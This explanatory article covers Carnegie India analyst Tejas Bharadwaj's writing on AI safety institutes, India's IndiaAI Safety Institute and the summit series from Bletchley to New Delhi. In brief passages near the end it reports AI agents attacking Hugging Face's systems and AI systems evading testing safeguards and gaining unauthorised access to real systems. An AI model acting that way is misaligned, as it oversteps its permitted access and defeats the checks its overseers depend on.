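# Tejas Bharadwaj on India's AI Policy, AI Safety Institute and Summit Diplomacy

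## Who is Tejas Bharadwaj, and what has he written about AI?

Tejas Bharadwaj is a senior research analyst in the Technology and Society Program of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi that is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. He works on space law, military technology and cybersecurity. Since 2024 he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI), mainly on the public bodies that test powerful AI systems for danger and the international rules for weapons that pick their own targets.

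Bharadwaj worked on space law before he turned to AI. According to his Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Tejas Bharadwaj*, he studied at the School of Law of the University of Petroleum and Energy Studies in Dehradun. In 2020 the International Institute of Space Law gave him an award for a paper on protecting dark skies from satellite constellations, large fleets whose reflected light disturbs astronomy. From 2020 to 2023 he co-led a team on space sustainability in the Space Generation Advisory Council, an organisation for students and young professionals, and wrote its report on how states carry out the United Nations' voluntary guidelines on space sustainability. He often discusses instruments without legal force in his later writing on AI and weapons.

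The biography lists AI among his areas of expertise, but the only AI work it describes is military. He also works on India's space sector, defence technology partnerships and cybersecurity policy. His other recent articles are on these subjects, with one mapping the agencies that run India's cybersecurity and another discussing the failure of an Indian launch vehicle in January 2026.

### His writing on AI

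Five publications on AI carry his name. He wrote one of them alone, as a chapter in a collection.

- February 2024: Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024), in *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, summarise the position India takes in international talks on weapons that can identify and attack targets without human intervention. Charukeshi Bhatt is a research analyst in the same programme.
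- June 2024: Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, follow the spread of these institutes from country to country and ask whether India needs one. Amlan Mohanty was then a fellow at Carnegie India.
- August 2024: Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, return to weapons, with more on where states agree and differ and on the probable reasons for India's stance.
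- April 2026: "The AI Safety Journey From Bletchley to Delhi", his chapter in Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues' *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), tracks the place of safety in four global AI summits. Five colleagues wrote or co-wrote the other chapters, and their views are their own.
- July 2026: Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega (2026), in *AI in Outer Space*, discuss AI and space security in an interview condensed from a Carnegie India podcast. He asks the questions. The answers belong to Almudena Azcárate Ortega of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation.

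His work on civilian AI policy consists of two short essays, one of them co-written. Both rely mostly on summit declarations and government announcements. The nearest thing to original data is a table in the 2026 essay that counts how often each summit declaration refers to AI safety. He appears not to have written a full study of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's national AI programme, although the June 2024 essay bases part of its argument on the mission's "seventh pillar", which concerns safe and trusted AI. Newspaper columns and press quotations by him on AI are also hard to find.

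### Frontier models, safety institutes and the summits

Mohanty and Bharadwaj define a frontier model as an AI model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. They take this definition from the British-led discussions of 2023. The standard rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in December 2026, and a promise to test frontier models covers new systems without being rewritten. Requiring a wide variety of tasks excludes specialised software, however dangerous. A program that only steers a weapon is not a frontier model, which is one reason the debates on AI safety and on autonomous weapons have run in separate forums.

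An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests AI models for risks and advises government. According to Mohanty and Bharadwaj, companies usually briefed officials on the risks of their own models before November 2023. At the first AI summit, companies committed to independent testing, and Britain launched an institute to build the skills for it. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union (EU) followed. By June 2024 the British institute had tested five models.

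These bodies differ in form and power. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the EU's AI Act, but the British institute has no regulatory powers and depends on companies' cooperation for access to their models. Two of the bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

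Much of this took shape at a series of intergovernmental AI summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain held the second in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes in an international network. The third, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is due to host the next in 2027. The agenda widened over the series. Nidhi Singh, who wrote the opening chapter of Singh and colleagues' collection, describes a shift from the existential risks of frontier systems at Bletchley to adoption and development in New Delhi.

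### The Global Technology Summit

Bharadwaj is also on the team that convenes the Global Technology Summit (GTS), Carnegie India's annual flagship event, which it hosts with India's Ministry of External Affairs. Ministers, officials, company executives and scholars give speeches and sit on panels, and some also meet privately. The GTS is not part of the AI summit series, and governments do not negotiate declarations there. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* describes the aim as a framework of engagement that meets the concerns of all stakeholders without hindering technological progress.

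Carnegie India opened in 2016, and the conference appears to have started the same year, since the eighth edition was held in December 2023 and counting back one per year puts the first in 2016. The ninth was not held until April 2025, so there was no conference in 2024.

The 2023 edition shows how the conference informs his writing. It ran from 4 to 6 December under the theme "Geopolitics of Technology", and Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) lists AI regulation, computing power and military applications on the last day. Less than three months later, Bharadwaj and Bhatt published their essay in a series on the main takeaways from the discussions there. The essay doesn't attribute its points to particular speakers, so a reader cannot tell which came from the conference and which from the authors' own reading.

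The ninth edition, from 10 to 12 April 2025, was the largest up to then. Carnegie India (2025) counted 2,002 people attending in person, ninety-eight speakers and more than 180 participants in closed-door sessions. Much of the public discussion of AI was about putting it to use. Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys and founding chairman of the authority behind India's digital identity system, argued that large-scale adoption is hard because people now mean to trust machines with decisions that humans used to make, and so judge the machines' errors more severely. He thought success in India would depend on a price of about one rupee per inference, or run of a model. A panel on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models had startled the industry, concluded that a country can build competitive AI on a modest budget. Its members wanted India to put innovation ahead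 of excessive regulation.

Safety received less attention. Speakers on a panel about the promise of AI, which Mohanty moderated according to the agenda in Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025), asked for wider access to safety tools and compatible rules across borders. A cybersecurity panel warned that AI lowers the technical barriers to attacks, and recommended principles that apply to any technology over norms written only for AI. Bharadwaj's colleague Konark Bhandari moderated the space security panel, which was the closest to Bharadwaj's own training.

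The 2025 conference held by Carnegie India, Bharadwaj's institution, devoted a keynote, a panel and a closed-door session to India's coming AI summit. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said the earlier summits had moved from worries about safety to a growing emphasis on tangible results. He wanted the Indian summit to showcase innovation and address shortages of computing power and talent. Bharadwaj's April 2026 essay gives much the same account of the summits from Bletchley onwards. The official account was presented at the conference a year before his essay, but this doesn't prove it influenced him, since anyone who reads the summit declarations in order can see the change. Carnegie India's recommendations from the 2025 discussions included an AI safety institute "rooted in democratic values". Mohanty and Bharadwaj had raised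 the idea of a national institute some ten months earlier.

The eight closed-door sessions in 2025 dealt with more practical matters. One, on building American AI infrastructure in India, was a "Track 1.5" meeting, which brings together officials and people from outside government. Participants complained about the AI Diffusion Rules, export controls from the last days of the Biden administration that capped sales of advanced chips, and asked for simpler rules. Carnegie India published summaries of these off-the-record sessions without saying who had argued what.

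A smaller companion event, the Innovation Dialogue, covers the technical side of technology policy. The foreign ministry also co-hosted the dialogue on 11 December 2025, which was an official pre-summit event of the AI Impact Summit, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025). Most of the dialogue's examples came from healthcare, agriculture and education.

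The tenth GTS took place in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) said the summit would focus on consolidating partnerships while countries rearrange their supply chains. The theme was Pravaah, or "flow", and "AI at scale" was one of four strands. The news agency IANS reported in *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026) that the organisers planned more than twenty-five public discussions and ten closed-door sessions, and expected over 350 speakers and participants.

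On 3 December, S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, spoke about what happens to power when technology spreads. He argued that governments and a few institutions had controlled nuclear weapons and spaceflight, and that the arrival of each had been unmistakable. With today's technologies "there's no Sputnik moment" (Open Magazine, *AI, innovation and geopolitics*, 2026), he said, because they are commercial, widely available and often open source. He called the result an "unstable equilibrium", in which technology keeps upsetting the balance and rivals keep restoring it with counter-measures. His example was the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, who have used AI to make up for scarce resources. Kumar (2026), reporting on the speech for the Hindi daily Jagran, presents the same example as a warning about technology in the wrong hands.

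The minister concluded that India needs stronger capabilities of its own, reliable supply chains and partners it can trust. Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) carries the same message in its headline. The danger he described comes from who holds the technology and what they do with it. AI safety institutes, at least as Britain first conceived them, start instead from a concern about what a powerful model might do even in the hands of a responsible company. The speech sets out the government's outlook, not Bharadwaj's.

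### Carnegie India's ties to government and industry

Carnegie India takes no institutional positions on public policy, and a notice beneath the essay by Bharadwaj and Bhatt attributes the views to the authors alone. But the centre is close to the government whose policies its analysts assess. The foreign ministry co-hosts its main conference and also conducts India's diplomacy on autonomous weapons. The February 2024 essay, from a series about that conference, calls India's choice of negotiating forum "convincing", a judgement that may well be right but does not come from a distant observer.

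Carnegie India had a second tie through the AI Impact Summit. Singh and colleagues disclose in a footnote that it was a knowledge partner, or supplier of expertise, to the summit's working group on AI for economic growth and social good. They also disclose that it contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI success stories that came out of that group. Bharadwaj's chapter covers a different working group, on safe and trusted AI, so his conflict is less direct than that of the colleagues who assess the Commons.

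Companies also pay for part of the conference. The backers of the 2025 edition included Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Ten months later, Meta and Amazon were among the thirteen AI developers that signed voluntary commitments in New Delhi. Bharadwaj discusses those commitments in his 2026 essay.

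## Why did he argue for an Indian AI safety institute, and what did India set up?

By mid-2024, India had a national AI programme with a safety component but no public body for testing AI models. That June, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for one, and the government announced an institute seven months later. In October 2026, the programme's chief operating officer still referred to the institute's "formal constitution" as a future step.

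### The argument of June 2024

According to the essay, official interest in the risks of AI began with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments responded by adopting principles for safe AI in the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the Global Partnership on AI, an alliance of twenty-nine countries. General principles are little help in judging a particular model, which testing bodies like Britain's can do. People had begun to call the spread of these bodies to other countries the "Bletchley effect". In Seoul, over twenty countries endorsed the role of such institutes. The founders of the planned international network wanted to pool testing resources, share findings and monitor particular harms together.

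Mohanty and Bharadwaj compare the hosts of the American, British, Singaporean and EU bodies, but discuss legal powers only for the British and EU ones. They think the network will succeed only if frameworks from such different organisations are "interoperable", so that one country can use another's work.

The government was already developing Indian safety tools under the seventh pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, and the authors argued that an Indian AI safety institute could give that work expertise and institutional backing. They expected industry to support it, because national testing capacity could help prevent burdensome regulation and make Indian rules compatible with those of other markets. They don't explain how testing would prevent regulation, but presumably a government that can examine a model directly has less need for blanket rules for every developer.

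Their remaining reason is diplomatic. India had signed the Bletchley Declaration and joined the Seoul ministerial statement, both of which endorsed the idea of safety institutes. An institute of its own would keep India involved in these discussions, including at the next summit in France.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Mohanty and Bharadwaj cite no company, survey or trade body to support their prediction about industry. They infer a "political appetite" for an institute from India's part in the Seoul ministerial statement, but twenty-seven countries and the EU joined that statement. India did not sign the more demanding Seoul document, the statement of intent to build the network. Mohanty and Bharadwaj list its signatories but don't mention India's absence.

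They also propose no structure, budget or powers for the institute, and don't say which of the four foreign models India should follow. They end the essay by asking the government to convene a "strategic dialogue" on whether India needs an institute. Within six months, the government had done something close to this. It had consulted industry, academia, civil society and international bodies on the institute's framework, scope and operational model, according to a December 2024 answer in the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2024). Nothing shows that the essay prompted the consultation, and others were making similar proposals at the time.

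### Designs from Chaudhuri and Sahiba

Rudra Chaudhuri, then the director of Carnegie India, sketched a design for an Indian institute in September 2024. His essay, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024), draws on discussions with people in industry, government and civil society, who he found were divided on the idea. Supporters thought an Indian institute could encourage other developing countries to build their own, and so prevent rich countries from setting the norms alone. They also thought it could supply testing skills that the government lacked. Sceptics, including some in industry, expected it to add another bureaucracy to a field that already involved many ministries, and some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

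This counts against Mohanty and Bharadwaj's prediction that industry would be supportive. Chaudhuri attributes much of the scepticism to a belief that existing institutes are essentially rule-making bodies. That belief was mostly wrong, since the British institute had no regulatory powers, but companies could reasonably fear that an Indian institute would gain such powers.

He proposed keeping the new body out of regulation altogether and leaving rules to the ministries. It need not be called an "institute". He imagined a physical site, perhaps at a leading technology university, with links to existing AI communities. Technologists from Kenya, Nauru, Germany or the United States could use its laboratories to work on agriculture, water or health. They would have cheap computing power and could adapt open-source language models with data from India and similar countries. Philanthropists might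 pay for some of it.

Chaudhuri's plan contains very little about testing. Mohanty and Bharadwaj wanted a recognisable kind of testing body and left its design open, whereas Chaudhuri designed something closer to an innovation centre that also worked on safety. His plan might have won over industry sceptics, but it is hard to see how the government could have used it to find out whether a new frontier model was dangerous.

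Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi, made a third proposal in October. In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024) recommended a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central office sets the agenda and universities, companies, civil society groups and government bodies do much of the work. She wanted the institute to advise policymakers as well as test systems, and to concentrate on how sectors such as healthcare and finance use AI. She also wanted it to be well funded and employ leading researchers.

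### The IndiaAI Mission

The institute is part of the much larger IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the time. The mission's seven pillars cover computing power, foundation models, shared datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups, and safe and trusted AI.

Computing power has grown fastest. The first target was 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. By January 2025 the mission had secured 18,693, according to *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau. A later explainer from the bureau put the number above 38,000 and the subsidised price at 65 rupees an hour. In October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, estimated demand at 10,000 GPUs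 for a new five-year supply agreement and said the first tender would cover half of them.

The mission also pays for Indian models. The Press Information Bureau reported in February 2026 that the mission had received more than 500 proposals and chosen twelve start-ups in its first two phases. One of the first four teams, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, launched a language model and a speech model on 26 November. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a shared alphabet for twelve Indian scripts, which cuts the number of tokens (the fragments a model processes) in Indian text by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's system. Such work makes AI cheaper in Indian languages but does not put India at the frontier, so an Indian institute would mostly need access to foreign models to do frontier testing.

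Bharadwaj has commented in print only on the mission's safety pillar. He has not published an assessment of its chips, models or overall budget.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, at a press briefing mainly about chips and a planned Indian AI model. The government's release confirms this date, though some accounts give an earlier one. Trisha Ray, previewing the New Delhi summit for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, put the launch in March 2024, which is when the IndiaAI Mission began.

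The institute has the hub-and-spoke form that Sahiba had recommended. The mission houses the hub, and partner institutions take on projects under the safety pillar. In May 2025 IndiaAI, the government body that runs the mission, called for partners and later extended the deadline to 9 July. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" and carry out work assigned by the hub. Universities, research bodies, government agencies, companies and start-ups could apply. Firms that build AI could therefore join the institute responsible for AI safety, though a firm's cell would not necessarily assess its own products.

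The institute has a broad mandate to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write frameworks and guidelines, train people, and prepare India for the next generation of AI systems. The call for partners gives it no power to demand access to a model or block a release, and does not mention staff or a separate budget.

Its projects are easier to count. The January 2025 announcement listed eight:

- "machine unlearning", which makes a model forget particular training data, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur;
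- synthetic data, at IIT Roorkee;
- reducing bias, at the National Institute of Technology Raipur;
- explaining how AI systems reach their results, with the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune as a partner;
- protecting privacy, shared among several institutes and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre;
- ethical certification, through a tool called Nishpaksh;
- auditing algorithms, through a tool called Parakh;
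- a framework for testing AI governance, with Amrita Vidyapeetham, a private university, as a partner.

The mission had already selected all eight projects when the minister announced the institute, and had opened a second round the month before on subjects such as watermarking, deepfake detection and stress testing. That round drew more than 400 proposals and produced five more projects, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). A year later the total was still thirteen. These projects are better evidence of what the safety pillar can fund than of what the institute has done. Most of the first eight deal with fairness, privacy and transparency, which affect many more Indians today than the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley. None of the eight is a programme for testing the most powerful models before release.

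Official descriptions differ on whether the institute is already operating. IndiaAI treated it as already established in its call for partners. In February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called it a "dedicated mechanism" for ethical, safe and responsible AI, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026). The same month, a Press Information Bureau explainer on India's AI governance guidelines listed it among the new institutions the country was establishing. On 1 October, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

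Six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, spoke at a technology conference in New Delhi. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that the mission meant to add to its thirteen projects after the institute was formally constituted. Most likely, India has a set of research grants and a plan for a network, but has not yet completed the institution meant to coordinate them. The headline is about right if an institute has to test models, but wrong if announcing an institute is enough to create one.

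There appears to be no public record of the institute testing a frontier model. India was not a founding member of the international network, and it is unclear whether it has joined since.

### Access to Mythos

Anthropic, the American AI developer, restricts its Mythos model to a small group of trusted organisations because the model is good at finding software weaknesses that attackers could exploit. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said India was discussing access with the company and American authorities. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), an IANS report, identified American export restrictions as the main obstacle. In the meantime CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, which is separate from the AI safety institute, was practising in a closed test environment on substitutes with an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities.

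CERT-In had obtained access to Claude Mythos by early November. Ministry sources said it would proceed slowly, so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The agency's purpose is to find security holes in Indian software, which is different from judging whether the model is safe to release. But it also plans to study the model's risks before using it more widely.

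CERT-In is a sensible choice for a cybersecurity tool, but the choice also shows how much bargaining it takes to obtain a restricted model. Mohanty and Bharadwaj wrote about building the capacity to test models but did not discuss how India would obtain them. The British institute relies on cooperation from companies, and India also needed cooperation from the American government.

### How the 2024 reasons have held up

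The diplomatic reason has turned out to be the weakest, because India's size and diplomacy were enough to get it into three international meetings on AI. It co-chaired the Paris summit less than two weeks after announcing its institute and before calling for partners, and it hosted the New Delhi summit a year later. In July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, addressed the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.

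An institute probably wouldn't have got India into the talks it was missing from in October 2026, either. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Washington in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected that the two leading AI powers should not settle safety rules between themselves. He based India's claim to take part on its place among the leaders of the Global South, not on technical expertise.

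Expertise may matter more to what India can say once it joins international talks, and the 2024 argument still stands in this narrower form. In Geneva, Singh said that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). According to a caption in the Hindustan Times article, others will define AI safety for the developing world if India waits.

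The need for expertise at home is the best-supported reason. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date" (a benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models). This is one researcher's sweeping verdict, but benchmarks are part of the institute's mandate, and Vatsa's university hosts one of the safety projects.

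The prediction that industry would support an institute is harder to judge. Start-ups were among the 400 applicants in the second round, which shows that some firms will take public money for safety research, but not whether they would let a public body test their products. The institute has no powers, so firms have had little to resist.

Compatibility with other markets could even suffer, because the institute is meant to write frameworks specific to India, based on Indian data and conditions. It has good reason to do so, since a test in English may miss failures in Tamil or Bengali. But a company selling abroad gains little from an Indian test that no foreign regulator recognises. The interoperability the authors hope for depends on joint work with other institutes, which the thirteen projects don't obviously provide.

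### The turn towards regulation

The remaining reason was that testing could help India avoid heavy regulation. But the EU's AI Office, one of the essay's examples, can both evaluate models and enforce a law, so testing doesn't automatically replace rules. India has not put the idea to a fair test, since it began considering a law before it had much capacity to examine frontier models.

For most of this period the government preferred what it calls a "techno-legal" approach, which builds safeguards into technical systems rather than relying on legislation alone. In February 2026 it did tighten the rules for online platforms, requiring them to remove AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it. On 8 October Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation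 framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm among its subjects. He also said industry must take "the primary responsibility" for these risks.

Two weeks later he went further and said the risks now justified a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that only months earlier the government had maintained that India did not yet need a law covering every sector. Shrivastava had also called for proper regulation and guardrails that month, citing Mythos and an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

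The ministry has not decided how broad the rules should be. In November its sources told reporters that strict rules from the ministry would affect everyone, and that regulators of critical sectors could be stricter. The telecoms regulator had just proposed that operators adopt board-approved AI policies, create safety committees and report serious incidents. Such sector rules could spare low-risk businesses the burden that worried Mohanty and Bharadwaj. But they would not cover a general-purpose model before a bank or telecoms company starts using it, and a safety institute would ideally test the model before then.

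On 6 December the Hindustan Times reported, in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), that the ministry attributed the consultation paper's delay to recent advances in AI. Mohanty and Bharadwaj wanted an institute to keep officials informed of such advances, among other things.

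## What did he make of the New Delhi summit and its silence on safety?

Bharadwaj returned to AI safety in April 2026, two months after India hosted the AI Impact Summit. In his chapter in Singh and colleagues' collection, he traces the term "AI safety" through four summit declarations and finds that the last omits the word "safety". The omission doesn't trouble him. In his account, governments began with a fear of existential threats, and the discussion "gradually matured" into how to make AI trustworthy, secure and reliable. He argues that India stayed committed to safety even though it didn't push for the word in the declaration.

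### The count

| Declaration | References to "AI safety" | Endorsers in his table | Absences he notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 9 countries and the EU | India, China, Russia, South Africa, Brazil |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | None |

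Some of the figures are inconsistent. The table's Seoul row gives a count of nine countries but lists ten, probably because the body of the chapter leaves out South Korea, the co-host. For Paris, the text gives fifty-seven states and the table gives fifty-eight.

The New Delhi total is less certain. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, first announced eighty-six countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three more countries had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to ninety-one, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Eighty-nine of those were countries. More may have signed by April, or Bharadwaj may have counted the two organisations twice. On any of these figures, more countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration than any other in the series.

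The table also lists India as a notable absentee from Seoul, although Mohanty and Bharadwaj had cited India's part in the Seoul ministerial statement as a reason for founding an institute. Both are correct, because the summit produced separate documents. A small group of leaders that did not include India adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. Ministers from a larger group of countries, including India, issued the ministerial statement the next day. The table covers only the leaders' declaration, so it makes the summit look much smaller than it was.

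### The institutes' turn to security

Bharadwaj connects the declining use of the word "safety" with changes in the safety institutes. At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, wanted governments to talk more about AI's opportunities and warned that Europe's regulation could impede innovation. Within months, the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. Bharadwaj also cites the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to centralise oversight of AI systems in the EU's AI Office, partly to reduce bureaucracy.

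In his view, the early institutes concentrated on managing risks and coordinating safety measures across borders. They now seek voluntary commitments from companies, help set global standards and test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. He says the focus has broadened from earlier concerns about bias and freedom of speech.

The British case looks more like a narrowing of the institute's scope. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. The institute had already been testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers under its old name, and it continued its work on severe risks with a new political justification.

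The choice of word can still matter, because a declaration that mentions only security can leave out the danger from a model's own faults. Security mostly concerns attackers and hostile states. Safety, as the Bletchley governments used the term, also covers those faults, including a model acting outside its developers' control.

### Inside the Delhi Declaration

Bharadwaj is right that the summit's declaration does not contain the word "safety". *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, also omits "safe", "risk" and "frontier". By contrast, the Bletchley governments had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in a passage the Atlantic Council quoted in its preview of the Indian summit.

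"Secure and Trusted AI" is one of the declaration's seven themes and takes up three sentences. The endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They note that understanding the "potential security aspects" remains important, but don't name any. Throughout the text they mostly "recognise" or "take note of" initiatives, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times.

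The word "safety" was already absent before the delegations arrived. A revised draft dated 10 February, circulated as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the same three sentences on security. Because this draft was a revision, it doesn't show whether an earlier version mentioned safety or which government might have objected.

Bharadwaj treats the list of endorsers as a diplomatic achievement. China, Russia and all the G7 countries signed, including the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. He sees this as a sign of "India's success in balancing divergent approaches to AI worldwide".

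The two returning governments had disliked the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that it offered no clarity on global governance and did too little about national security, while the United States wanted more attention to opportunity and less to regulation. The Delhi Declaration hardly answered the British complaint, since it has no plan for global governance and only a general sentence on security. Both governments probably signed because it committed them to so little that they had no reason to stay out. India deserves credit for getting rivals to endorse the same document, but their signatures are weak evidence that they agree on how to govern AI.

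### The Safety Commons and the company commitments

Bharadwaj cites the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI as evidence that India still cared about safety. The group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared global repository to help countries in the Global South test, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The declaration recognises a "Trusted AI Commons", a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. The two are probably the same project, in which case the word "safety" was dropped even from the name of the initiative he cites as evidence.

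The contents of the Commons matter more than its name, because a government with few specialists could save a lot of time by borrowing tests instead of writing them, and could add its own languages. But a repository only supplies the tools. Someone still has to get access to a model, run the tests and act on bad results. The declaration doesn't assign these tasks to anyone or give the Commons a budget or timetable.

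Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, which should help governments study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures that developers have neglected. This has some value for safety, since safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages.

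Neither Delhi commitment deals with dangerous capabilities. In Seoul, sixteen companies had promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable and to explain how they would stay below it. The Delhi commitments were new, but they did not extend the ones made in Seoul.

### The limits of a word count

Bharadwaj counted how often phrases appear in the declarations that diplomats agreed on. He doesn't adjust the counts for the length of each text or explain how he treated titles and variants. More seriously, the counts miss much of the summits' practical work because it happened outside the declarations. The Bletchley plan for governments to test models before release and the Seoul company commitments were both in separate documents.

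Comparing everything each summit produced is fairer to India because it includes the Commons, but the trend is much the same. The first two summits led to testing bodies and promises about severe risks, whereas New Delhi mainly produced usage data, language tests and voluntary platforms. The phrase count fits this trend, though it is weak evidence by itself.

Indian officials still talk about safety. In July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior foreign minister, told the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance that India wanted AI to be "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", according to IANS. The word's absence from the summit text in February therefore reflects the negotiation of that text more than a settled Indian policy.

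### Did India sideline safety?

In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), Bharadwaj's colleague Nidhi Singh and Balaraman Ravindran respond to a common "narrative" that India had moved away from safety and left frontier risks behind. Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI and now sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI. He knows the negotiations well, but he was also defending his own work.

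In the collection, Nidhi Singh makes the fuller case for India's emphasis. Earlier summits mainly discussed how to build and govern frontier models, which only a few countries do. India asked how AI could reach poor and remote users, and who controls the computing power and data it depends on. Singh also worries that rules shaped by the leading developers could entrench their position. In her view, spreading AI and its benefits is a legitimate basis for international cooperation in its own right, and governments need not deal with safety first.

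This is a good argument for giving development six of the seven themes, but a weaker one for leaving risk out of the seventh. A cyberattack using a frontier model can hit an Indian hospital as easily as an American one, and a country with fewer defences may suffer more. India's efforts to obtain Mythos for its cybersecurity agency stem from that concern. The declaration could have mentioned such dangers without taking anything away from access or development.

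Other governments soon returned to frontier risks. On 21 September, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warned that capable AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. At least sixteen of the twenty countries had endorsed the Delhi Declaration in February, so endorsing it did not mean they had stopped worrying about these risks. Bharadwaj's account of a debate that had outgrown its early fears was out of date within half a year.

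### Is there an appetite for a global watchdog?

In April Bharadwaj judged that there was little appetite, especially among the countries at the forefront of AI, for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. As evidence he cited a statement at the New Delhi summit in which, by his account, the United States strongly opposed any global mechanism for governing AI and preferred regulation and voluntary measures under a national policy.

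One statement is limited evidence for a claim about several governments. But most of the leading developers are in the United States, so a watchdog without US participation would have little to inspect.

American policy has changed only modestly since then. At the end of September, Donald Trump agreed with AI executives that companies would set up their own controls and submit them to internal and independent outside reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement as mainly self-regulation.

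The demand has grown elsewhere. The leaders who signed the September statement asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. This is close to the kind of body Bharadwaj thought unlikely. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa signed, but the United States, China and India are not on the published list.

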